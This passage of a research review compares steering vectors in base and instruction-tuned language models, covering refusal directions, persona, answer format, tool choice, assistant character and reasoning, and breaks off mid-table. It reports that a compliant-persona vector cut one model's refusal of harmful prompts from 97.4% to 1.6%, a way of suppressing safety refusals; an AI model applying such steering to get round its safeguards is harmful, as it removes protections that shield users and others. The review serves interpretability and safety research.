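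Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, makes the strongest case that safety training builds something new. Across the training of OLMo-3-7B, he compared the refusal direction and a set of three directions that separate moral stories and judgements from neutral text. The table gives cosine similarities.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated directions, by chance | 0.012 |
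| Upper limit for 95% of random directions that follow the spread of the activations | 0.070 |
| Refusal direction: base model and chat model | 0.155 |
| Moral directions: base model and fine-tuned model | 0.757 |
| Moral directions: early in pretraining and at its end | 0.869 |

The two refusal directions have very little in common, although their similarity of 0.155 is about twice what chance would explain. Vectors from different halves of the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts agreed almost perfectly within each model, so noise does not explain the low similarity. The similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model's direction was not drifting towards the chat model's. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions come from pretraining and that refusal is "a fresh post-training construction".

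He often compares the 0.155 with 0.999, the similarity that the moral directions reach by the end of pretraining. This exaggerates the contrast, because the 0.999 is not a similarity between the base model and the tuned model. Between those two models, the moral directions have a similarity of only 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. That is still much higher than 0.155.

In a further experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tested what information the tuned model uses when it refuses. He took pairs of closely matched requests that the model judged differently and copied part of the activation for one request into the model's run on the other. If the refusal signal moves with the copied part, refusal depends on that part. He copied between 1 and 16 directions with moral content and measured how much of the full effect they carried over.

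Copying 16 moral directions carried over 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction carried over 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a harm signal and much information from outside the moral directions, but little on the broader moral content. The estimate comes from only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a closely related difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

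Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions accounted for more than 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so that model appears to use broad moral content for both. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between. Even if safety training always attaches refusal to something the model learned earlier, what it attaches refusal to may differ between model families.

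For OLMo-3, the most plausible account is that pretraining produced a representation of harm and tuning produced most of the connection from harm to refusal. However, the direct evidence for tuning's role is a low cosine similarity, and vectors pointing in quite different directions can produce the same behaviour.

### One direction or several?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal from two chat models. Some concerned safety, such as requests for help with crimes, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, that no model could carry out, or that treated the model as a person. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.917, but the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.127 with a general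 safety direction.

Adding any of the vectors nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had a similarity of 0.234 with the safety direction. At high strength, it made Gemma-2-9B refuse every harmful request in the test and 97% of the benign ones. The vectors differed in the style of response they produced. This one produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while the vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

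So OLMo-3's base direction might still cause refusals, perhaps in another style as LLaMA 1's did, even though its similarity to the tuned direction is 0.155. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for finer features in the activations. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects. Some of the core could have come from pretraining and some of the tail from safety training, but the researchers did not test base models.

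Some of the similarities may be low because the prompts came from different datasets. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.127 with one safety direction and 0.550 with another, whose prompts came from the same dataset as the incomplete requests. Both safety directions should represent roughly the same thing, so the source of the prompts must affect the similarity a good deal.

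Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by matching their prompts closely. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model should decline because it can't know the answer. Its partner would ask for a real person's number, which the model should decline for privacy. Each of these prompts had a control prompt with the same topic and wording that the model should answer. They used 213 of these four-prompt sets on six chat models from three families.

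The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part and a part specific to its type. The shared part had a length of between 0.92 and 0.95. These lengths follow from the cosine similarities, so they are not additional evidence that the directions agree. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along the line midway between them, which is 0.94 for c = 0.75 and 0.71 even for vectors at right angles.

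The overlap matters for the incompetent refusals of older base models. If "I don't know" and "I won't" share most of a direction in chat models, then a base model that had learned only the first from human text would already have much of what it needed for the second. But the overlap was uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A signal for not knowing therefore does not seem to include much of what marks a request as unsafe.

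None of this settles how many directions a researcher needs in order to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested that by adding up to five vectors at once:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single vector is enough both to produce and to suppress it, and further vectors add little. By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both chat models they tested. Different ways of computing the vector gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, so a one-dimensional behaviour can have more than one such direction.

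Refusal for other reasons was harder to control. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions could not reliably control this behaviour. The refusals persisted in Llama, and the interventions damaged the text in Qwen. The direction for safety refusals also had little effect on these refusals.

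The two groups studied different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the large overlap that Son and colleagues found. A model that refuses because it was prompted to is following an instruction, and it may not represent the request as either harmful or unanswerable. Wang and colleagues also computed their two sets of vectors differently. For safety, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before any answer. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of finished answers, when the model has already refused or complied. Some of the difference in dimensions may come from this difference in method.

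### The speaker behind the refusal

Whether a model refuses also depends on the character, or persona, it is writing as. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a vector for a compliant persona by comparing instructions to be compliant against instructions to be the opposite. With this vector added, Llama-3.1-8B refused 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts, down from 97.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona vector was only weakly opposed to the refusal vector (cosine similarity −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so it was not just the refusal vector reversed.

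Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts on refusal late in the network, after the model has already computed that it should refuse. In Llama, adding the refusal vector at an early layer did not bring refusals back, but adding it at two late layers raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. Their strongest evidence comes from removing the persona direction from the activations, which returned the refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference.

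That result is weaker than it looks, because removing the persona direction at the same layer where the vector was just added mostly undoes the addition. If anything, it shows that Llama refuses normally with no persona component at that layer. Removing the direction two layers later still brought refusals back to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the vector acts mainly in the layers after that second removal point.

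The persona vector also made 56% of Llama's answers incoherent or only partly responsive, so full compliance does not account for much of the drop in refusals. None of the eleven conditions added a random vector of the same length as a control. The experiment shows that strong steering along a persona direction can override refusal, but not that ordinary refusal depends on that direction.

A simpler experiment with Pythia, which used no vectors, also suggests that the speaker matters. The base model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers. When the September 2024 experiment added Vicuna's opening description, in which an AI assistant gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", the model refused all the harmful requests, though many of these refusals were again incompetent. The description does not mention harm or refusal. But a base model can continue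 a conversation as a polite assistant or as a villain's henchman, and the two would respond very differently to a request for help with a crime. Safety training may therefore work partly by making the model write as the assistant without a description.

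## Do the same directions steer base and instruction-tuned models equally well?

Instruction-tuned models have usually responded more strongly than their base counterparts when researchers steered both towards answer formats, shorter answers, explanation by analogy or particular software tools. But the gap ranges from very large to none, and part of it comes from tests that a base model would fail however well the steering vector worked. It is also hard to tell whether tuning changed the direction, the layers that respond to it, or just the model's ability to answer a question.

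### Format and length

Stolfo and colleagues made vectors for instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase, in German or as JSON. Each vector is the average difference in activation between requests with the instruction and the same requests without it. When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, four instruction-tuned models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example by using no commas. Adding each model's own vectors raised this to about 30%.

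Stolfo and colleagues then steered two base models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with each model's own vectors and, separately, with vectors from its tuned version. The tuned version's vectors made both base models follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. In the 2B model, these vectors also worked better than the base model's own, both with and without the instruction in the prompt. They do not claim this advantage for the 9B model. The format test has 163 prompts, so a difference of five percentage points would be only about eight answers.

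A conciseness vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and larger coefficients shortened them further. In Phi-3, a small tuned model from Microsoft, the same kind of vector shortened a film plot from 324 words to one coherent 23-word sentence.

The tuned models' vectors worked in the base models, so the base models' later layers could already use these directions. Tuning probably improved an earlier step. A base model that reads "answer in lowercase" may not be about to comply, and its activation will then contain less of the wanted behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that prompts on which a model fails to follow the instruction may give weaker vectors.

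Steering strength may also explain some of the 2B result. For format instructions, the method sets the strength from the average activation on prompts that contain the instruction. If the instruction shifts a tuned model's activations further along the direction, the tuned model's vector may push the base model harder than the base model's own vector does.

Another possibility is that the vectors mostly make certain words more likely. To score a token, a model multiplies its final activation by that token's row of weights. Multiplying a steering vector by the same rows shows which tokens it promotes. In Phi-3, the JSON vector promotes tokens such as an opening brace and "JSON", and the German vector promotes "die" and "im". A tuned model keeps its base model's vocabulary and probably most of these rows, so a vector that promotes tokens directly should work in both models, however tuning changed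 the layers in between.

When Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from instructions to avoid a word, adding it made that word more likely. To make the model avoid a word, they had to subtract the vector for including it. They did not test whether these word vectors transfer to base models. Conciseness is harder to explain as a preference for particular words, although a vector that made a model more likely to end its answer would have much the same effect.

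### Analogies in seven pairs of models

Xu compared more models (seven base models from three families, and their tuned versions) but steered each one only with its own vector. The vectors came from 600 concepts, such as how bar codes work, taken from questions on Reddit forums. Xu used another 100 concepts to choose the layer and 300 to test the tuned models. Each test prompt asked for a technical explanation, and steering succeeded if the model explained by analogy anyway.

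At high strengths, the raw vectors made models repeat the word "imagine" endlessly, so Xu removed the part of each vector that directly promoted that word. This shortened the vectors by only 1% to 5%.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy, its fluency and whether it addressed the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, as in AxBench. In the table, the steered scores come from the 100 concepts used to choose the layer, and the unsteered scores come from the 300 test concepts.

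| Model | Base, steered | Tuned, steered | Tuned, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 3.22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.98 |

The vector clearly works in the tuned Gemma-2-9B. On the test concepts, it raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. Subtracting the vector from prompts that invited an analogy lowered the rating for analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. (Asking for an analogy in words did better still, with an overall score of 4.54.)

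The low scores of the Gemma base models are much harder to interpret. Xu reports that these models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question under all conditions. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, their harmonic mean could not exceed

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) = 2.4

This score is lower than any tuned model's score without steering. Even if a vector had made Gemma-2-9B produce excellent analogies about the wrong subject, a gap of about 1.5 points would have remained. Xu acknowledges that a failure to steer these models can't be fully separated from their general inability to follow instructions.

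Xu's tables give unsteered scores only for tuned models, so they don't establish whether steering had any effect on the base models. This matters most for Qwen-2.5-14B, the main example of a base model that steers almost as well as its tuned version (3.05 against 3.14). The tuned version scored 2.98 without steering, so the base model might also have scored about 3 if the vector had no effect and it gave an ordinary technical explanation.

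An ordinary explanation can score that well because the judge graded leniently. It gave the unsteered answers of three tuned models an average of about 2.7 for analogy quality, while 15 human raters gave a sample of such answers 1.32, close to the score for no analogy. The humans and the judge still ranked the answers in the same order, with prompted answers best and unsteered answers worst.

The near-tie also depends on which of the tuned model's scores we use. The tuned Qwen-2.5-14B scored 3.78 on the 300 test concepts with a coefficient of 2.0. The base model might also have improved at that strength, but Xu does not report its score on those concepts.

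### Does more instruction exposure make steering easier?

Xu concludes that every base model has the analogy direction, and that models can use it better the more they have been exposed to instructions. Qwen's base models score highest, followed by Llama's and then Gemma's, which fits the idea that Qwen's pretraining data included instructions and Gemma's did not.

But Xu did not measure exposure. The ranking relies on what is known about each family's training data, and the published accounts for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 leave out a good deal. Three families can be ranked in six ways, so the predicted order would have a one-in-six chance of appearing even if exposure had no effect.

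Llama does not fit the explanation well either. In the list of models, Xu describes its pretraining as next-token prediction without instruction data, the same as Gemma's. If that is right, exposure to instruction data can't explain why Llama's base model scored 2.35 and Gemma's between 1.36 and 1.88. In the discussion, Xu instead places Llama's pretraining between the other two, but offers no evidence about the data.

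A simpler explanation is that exposure to many questions and answers makes a base model better at answering questions, which the score rewards with or without a vector. Xu replies that the Qwen base models can follow instructions, but that how well they can be steered still depends on their pretraining. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because Qwen's base models differ from Gemma's in both exposure and ability to answer questions.

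Xu also compared the directions themselves. The table gives the cosine similarity between each base model's vector and its tuned version's, first at the pair of layers where the similarity was highest and then at the layer where steering worked best in the tuned model.

| Model | Best pair of layers | Same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
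| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Qwen stands out in the first column, which shows Xu's geometric evidence. But Llama, which steers better than Gemma as a base model, has the lowest similarity. In the second column, Qwen's lead disappears, and two of the three Gemma pairs agree better than any Qwen pair. The best match for Qwen-2.5-32B was selected from 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of layers. A similarity of 0.97 is far too high to be chance, but it may occur at layers where the vector plays little role in producing analogies. An early layer, for example, may mostly represent the wording of the prompt.

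Xu's third kind of evidence is the KL divergence that steering causes. In the Gemma-2-9B base model, this divergence is at most 0.018, which Xu treats as low enough to call the direction inert. Elsewhere, however, Xu calls the same divergence high. In the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, the divergence is only 0.004, yet Xu concludes that the direction is "already wired in", so steering merely reinforces an existing pathway.

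A low KL divergence can't support both conclusions without further evidence. It could mean "already wired in" if the model used analogies so often that a further push changed little. But the unsteered Qwen-2.5-32B had the joint-lowest rating for analogy quality of the seven tuned models (2.62), and asking it for an analogy raised that to 4.36, so it had plenty of room to change. The size of the push also matters, and the same coefficient is evidently not an equal push in both families. The tuned Qwen models kept improving up to a coefficient of 2.0, the largest tested, while the Gemma models got worse above 1.0.

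Other experiments suggest that Gemma 2 base models can be steered. Stolfo and colleagues steered the format of the 2B and 9B models' answers and the length of the 9B model's answers, and the September 2024 refusal experiment made the 9B model refuse. The analogy direction may be less well connected than these others, or Xu's base-model vectors may have been poor. Testing the tuned Gemma models' analogy vectors in the base models would help distinguish these explanations, since a vector from the tuned 2B model steered the 2B base model's answer format better than the base model's own vector did.

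Xu's study is consistent with tuning having built a connection in Gemma, but it does not favour that explanation over a change in the representation, because the directions changed a good deal in Gemma and the base models could hardly answer the questions.

### Choosing a tool

A language model can use tools, which are programs that do things like look up the weather or send an email. It calls a tool by writing its name and some details in a fixed format. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered which tool a model calls. The prompt already contains the opening of the call, so the model only has to write the name, which makes this a fairer test of base models.

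For each of 15 tools, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two requests that need that tool. To switch a call from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference to the model's activations. They did this once, at the last layer, before the model wrote anything.

The 15 tools give 210 ordered pairs. The table shows how often the steered model wrote the target tool's full name and how often it wrote at least the first token.

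| Model | Full name, base | Full name, tuned | First token, base | First token, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 7% | 27% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 31% | 27% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 73% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% | 66% | 81% |

The full-name scores are lower partly because four of the names begin with "get". Steering at the last layer affects only the first new token, so it can make a model write "get" but can't control which of the four names the model completes. In the larger tuned models, this limits success to about 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%, and the best of these models nearly reach that limit.

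Failure to understand the task does not fully explain the base models' lower scores. Without steering, the Gemma 3 4B base model named the right tool for 10 of the 15 requests, and its tuned version did so for 14. On the requests that each model got right, steering worked for 26% of pairs in the base model and 58% in the tuned one. For Llama, the figures are 46% and 60%. Xu's comparison does not include this check.

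Stronger steering narrows the gap between base and tuned models. In a smaller experiment with five tools, raising the coefficient from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the Gemma 3 12B base model's successes from 40 to 54 out of 60, while the tuned version's rose from 54 to 60. The 27B base model's successes rose from 48 to 58. But stronger steering did not close the gap in a separate test, where the 4B base model peaked at 80% with a coefficient of 1.0 and fell to 65% at 3.0, while the tuned version stayed at 100%.

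On some lists of real tools, the gap disappeared or reversed. With the tools of a simulated airline help desk, the 27B base model wrote the target's first token in 97% of cases and the tuned version in 77%. Llama's two versions tied at 80%. These tests are less reliable than the results in the table because they used only 30 pairs and reused requests that had helped produce the vectors.

Steering was also more fragile in base models. When Wu and colleagues added a short description of each tool to the prompt, the success rate fell from 50% to 20% in the Gemma 3 4B base model and from 77% to 50% in the Llama base model. In the tuned versions, it fell from 97% to 90% for Gemma and rose from 77% to 90% for Llama.

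### What tuning changed in tool choice

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations can be used to identify the tool a request needs. They compared each new request's activation with the average activation for each available tool and picked the closest. On a function-calling benchmark, this method picked the right tool for 75% of requests in the Gemma 3 4B base model, while the model's output named the right tool for only 3%. In the instruction-tuned version, the method was right for 74% of requests and the model's output was right for 92%.

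The base model's activations may represent little more than the request's topic. A small text encoder given only the request, with no list of tools, found the right tool 81% of the time. A request about rain differs from one about share prices whether or not the model is choosing a tool, so the activations don't establish that the base model identifies the right tool internally but fails to output it.

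The two models represent these requests similarly in their middle layers. At layer 17 of 34, averages from the tuned model identified the right tool from the base model's activations 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the base model's own averages and 20% for guessing. At the last layer, the tuned model's averages were right 31% of the time and the base model's own 57%. So the models seem to diverge mainly between the middle layers and the output, though the base model's averages showed no such drop at the last layer when used on the tuned model.

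The change there may be that steering vectors align better with the tool names' output directions. Each token has an output direction, based on the row of weights that sets its score. At the last layer, the more a steering vector points along the difference between the two names' output directions, the more it raises the target tool's score relative to the original tool's. The vectors' cosine similarity with that difference was 0.07 in the Gemma 3 4B base model and 0.12 in the tuned version. For Llama, the figures were 0.12 and 0.18. Across the model pairs, the similarity was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high in the tuned models. Random vectors had an average absolute similarity of 0.013.

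Even similarities this small can affect which tool the model calls. Ignoring the model's final rescaling step, a vector of length 10 with a similarity of 0.07 moves the relative score by 0.7, and one with a similarity of 0.12 moves it by 1.2. If the original tool leads by 1.0, only the second vector changes the call.

To check whether the base model could respond to a well-aligned vector, Wu and colleagues kept only the part of each vector along the target name's output direction and rescaled it to the full vector's length. This switched all 30 test calls in both versions of Gemma 3 4B, whereas the full vector had switched 50% in the base model and 97% in the tuned one. The base model can therefore turn a push towards a name into that name, but it produces less of that push itself when a request calls for a different tool.

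All the earlier layers contribute to the activation at the last layer. If more of that activation lies along the direction of the tool's name after tuning, the earlier layers are turning more of the difference between requests into a difference in what the model will write. Together with the similar representations in the middle layers, this suggests that tuning mainly strengthened the connection from an existing representation to the output.

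But alignment doesn't explain everything. In the Gemma models, the aligned part at its natural length switched no calls, and the remainder switched only 7% in the base model and 17% in the tuned one. The full vector's effect therefore depends on both parts. In Llama, tuning improved the alignment by half, yet the full vector switched 77% of these 30 calls in both the base and tuned versions.

### A small model with features but no steering

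Wu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to count features that respond to only one of the 15 tools. In the smallest pair, Gemma 3 270M, the base model had 77 such features at the deepest layer they tested and the tuned version had 16, yet steering had no effect in the base model. This might seem to show that the base model represents the tools without connecting those representations to its output.

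But steering did nothing in the tuned version either, so we can't conclude much about tuning from this result. Both versions got one request in 15 right without steering and reached one target in 15 with it, which is what a model would score by writing the same name every time. A model this small probably can't do the task at all. The feature counts are also hard to compare, because the two versions have separate autoencoders, and a feature that responds only to the weather tool may just respond to talk of weather.

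### A connection or a representation?

Only the tool-calling comparison suggests that tuning changed how a representation connects to the model's output, rather than creating a new representation. Tuning mostly strengthened an existing connection, since steering already switched between 27% and 62% of calls in base models with at least 4 billion parameters. The base models could also already act on the format vectors, but there tuning probably improved what a model computes when it reads an instruction. The analogy scores could reflect either change or a better ability to answer questions.

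The evidence from tool calling would be stronger if it included steering base models at their middle layers. In the tuned Gemma 3 4B, about 60% of the way through the network, the steering vector switched 92 of the 210 calls, while a vector of the same length along the target name's output direction switched 2. Removing the steering vector's components along the tool names' output directions made no difference at that layer, but at the last layer it cut the successes from 120 to 1. The tuned model's later layers can therefore turn an earlier representation of the choice into the right name. Wu and colleagues compared layers this way only in tuned models, so we don't know how well a base model's later layers can do the same.

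## Can vectors alone make a base model act as an assistant or reason step by step?

A few dozen trained vectors can make at least one recent base model hold a short conversation as an assistant. In mathematics, vectors trained by reinforcement learning can recover most of the improvement from full training. Both results suggest that the base models already had many of the skills needed. But for most of these models, the pretraining data probably included a great many questions and answers. Part of the gain in mathematics also comes from simple changes, such as opening an answer well or giving it in the right format.

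### A conversation from a frozen base model

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trained vectors for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, without changing the model's weights. One vector for each of the 36 layers required training about 92,000 numbers. Some runs used three vectors per layer, added after the attention block, after the feed-forward block and at the end of the layer, for a total of about 276,000 numbers.

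The training text came from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. Across 11 runs, the experimenter trained the vectors on between 100 and 20,000 conversations to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages. Two of the runs produced gibberish.

The test had 25 tasks, mostly short scripted conversations. In one, the user asks for the capital of France, then for its history, then for its population. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded the answers on instruction following, helpfulness, coherence, and ending each turn with the proper marker. With the best vectors, the base model scored close to Alibaba's own tuned version, and the steered model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant.

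The steered model's main weakness was that it often didn't stop after its answer and wrote the user's next message as well. It did this less than the unsteered base model, but the problem got worse in long conversations and in repetitive ones, such as a series of sums. One of the better runs, with its vectors scaled up by half, usually got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages.

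A constant vector is poorly suited to ending a turn at the right point because it is applied with equal strength at every token. It can make the end marker more likely, but the frozen layers have to determine where an answer is complete. At three times their normal strength, the vectors tended to make the model answer in Spanish, and above about four times, the model ended its turn immediately. With the vectors' sign reversed, the model still wrote conversations but rarely ended a turn. The prompt was therefore probably enough to start a conversation, and the vectors did more to keep the model to its own part in it.

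The training setup may also be a cause. Because of memory limits, the experimenter cut each training example to 256 tokens, which must have removed the ends of many answers. The experimenter also suspects that too much of the vectors' capacity was used for predicting what users write, since runs with 20,000 conversations were worse at ending turns than runs with fewer.

The scores are only a rough guide because they come from one AI grader and a small set of tasks. The experimenter didn't entirely agree with them, and generally preferred a run trained on 1,250 conversations to one trained on 100, regardless of the scores. A useful comparison would be the same base model with a written description of an assistant in its prompt, since one such description alone changed how often Pythia refused harmful requests.

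The vectors could also store a lot of information. The hundred training conversations had at most 256 tokens each, or 25,600 in total, and the largest runs trained about eleven parameters per token. The vectors worked in conversations outside the training data, so they captured more than the training text, but they could easily hold the equivalent of a long description of how an assistant behaves.

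The choice of base model limits the conclusion most. Qwen3's pretraining text included synthetic question-answering and instructions, so it may have contained a huge number of assistant-like dialogues. The experiment supports its hypothesis that a modern base model has learned enough about AI assistants for a vector to select that character. It doesn't show whether this would work on a model trained only on human text. Training the same kind of vectors on Pythia, which predates ChatGPT's spread across the web, would test that better.

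### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's character in tuned models and then tried it out in base models. Most of the team work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme. They had three tuned models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. For every role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model really took on the part. They did the same for answers in which the model simply spoke as itself. The axis is the difference:

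axis = mean(h as the default Assistant) − mean(h over all the roles)

This direction is close to the main axis along which the roles differ, the first principal component of the role vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in all three models. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant's end of the axis, and the bard and ghost roles lie near the other end.

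Steering a tuned model away from the assistant's end makes it more likely to adopt another persona. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". With some steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant's end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt gave them a villainous persona and then asked for something harmful.

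Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only if its level along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (0.5, 3) has a component of 0.5 along v, which is 1.5 below τ, so capping changes it to (2, 3). It leaves (4, 3) unchanged. At the best settings, capping cut harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, but the researchers chose those settings using results from the same kinds of test.

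The researchers took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" rather than questions, and had the model continue each one 400 times at every steering strength. A base model can complete a sentence well, so this test avoids the problem in Xu's comparison, where the Gemma base models could hardly answer the question.

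Steering towards the assistant made both base models describe more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer spiritual or religious ones. Their self-descriptions became friendlier and more helpful. Gemma's also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. (These categories are somewhat loose, because the researchers drew them up after another model had summarised the responses.)

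Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that tuning later adds associations such as being an AI. The base models' later layers can evidently respond to the axis, so tuning didn't create all of the axis's connections to the output. But in the base models, the axis mainly brought out a kind human professional. On this evidence, tuning had to add at least part of the assistant's character or draw it from elsewhere in the model.

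They also report that the main directions of variation between roles are nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. But the base model was only reading the tuned model's answers, and answers given as a ghost differ from answers given as an engineer in ways that any good predictor of text would pick up. The result suggests that the base model distinguishes the roles, but doesn't tell us whether it could play them.

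### Examples in the prompt and very narrow tuning

Before anyone tried vectors, researchers had found simple ways to get assistant-like answers from base models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues put a short description and three fixed examples of good answers in front of each question, and strong base models then answered almost as well as their tuned versions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on answers with the questions removed, or on a single narrow task such as writing poems, and the models then followed many unrelated instructions. They got a similar effect from a few handwritten rules, one of which made the end marker gradually more likely as an answer grew longer. A similar rule might have helped with the Qwen3 vectors, which apply the same push regardless of the answer's length.

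These results also support the view that base models can already answer requests, but they don't show that a constant vector could make them do it. Gröger and colleagues found that the activation changes caused by examples in a prompt depend more on the input than those caused by fine-tuning. The part of the change shared across all inputs was nearly at right angles to the shared part of the change from LoRA. Examples and training can therefore produce similar behaviour through different changes to the activations.

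### Switching vectors on at chosen tokens

Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers make them by training a model further, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, as checked by a program. Developers also use distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's worked solutions.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while a thinking model decides how to steer it. The method has several steps:

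1. Collect about 430,000 sentences from thinking models' solutions and sort them into 10 to 20 kinds of reasoning step, using a small sparse autoencoder. Checking a result and going back to revise an approach are typical kinds.
2. For each kind, train a vector that makes the frozen base model more likely to write the thinking model's sentences of that kind. Train one more, the bias vector, on randomly chosen solutions to capture their general style.
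3. As the base model writes a new solution, run the text so far through the thinking model and use its activations to identify the kind of step that should come next.
4. Add the vector for that kind to the base model's activations, trying several strengths. Keep the resulting token that the thinking model finds most probable.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first four thinking models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning.

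| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

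The last entry is the paper's best-known number, 91%. QwQ-32B scored 23 points above the base model and the hybrid scored 21 points above it, so the hybrid recovered 21/23 of the gap. Xu cites this as base models recovering 91% of thinking-model performance with extracted vectors, but the vectors were trained, and the figure is the best of ten results. On grade-school mathematics, the share of the gap recovered ranged from 0% to 82%, though most of those gaps were only two to four points wide. The same base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another, which is twice the difference between the hybrid and QwQ-32B.

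In a revised version of the paper, the hybrid recovers about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only about 11% for distilled ones, and the pair behind the 91% figure now recovers 14.3% on MATH500. The difference between the two kinds of training makes sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model has produced itself, while distillation can supply methods it would never have tried. But a single result that falls from 91% to 14.3% between versions is weak evidence either way.

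### How much the thinking model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues conclude from the hybrid that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning, and that thinking models mostly learn when to use them. For the pair with the 91%, they removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the hybrid | MATH500 | Gap recovered |
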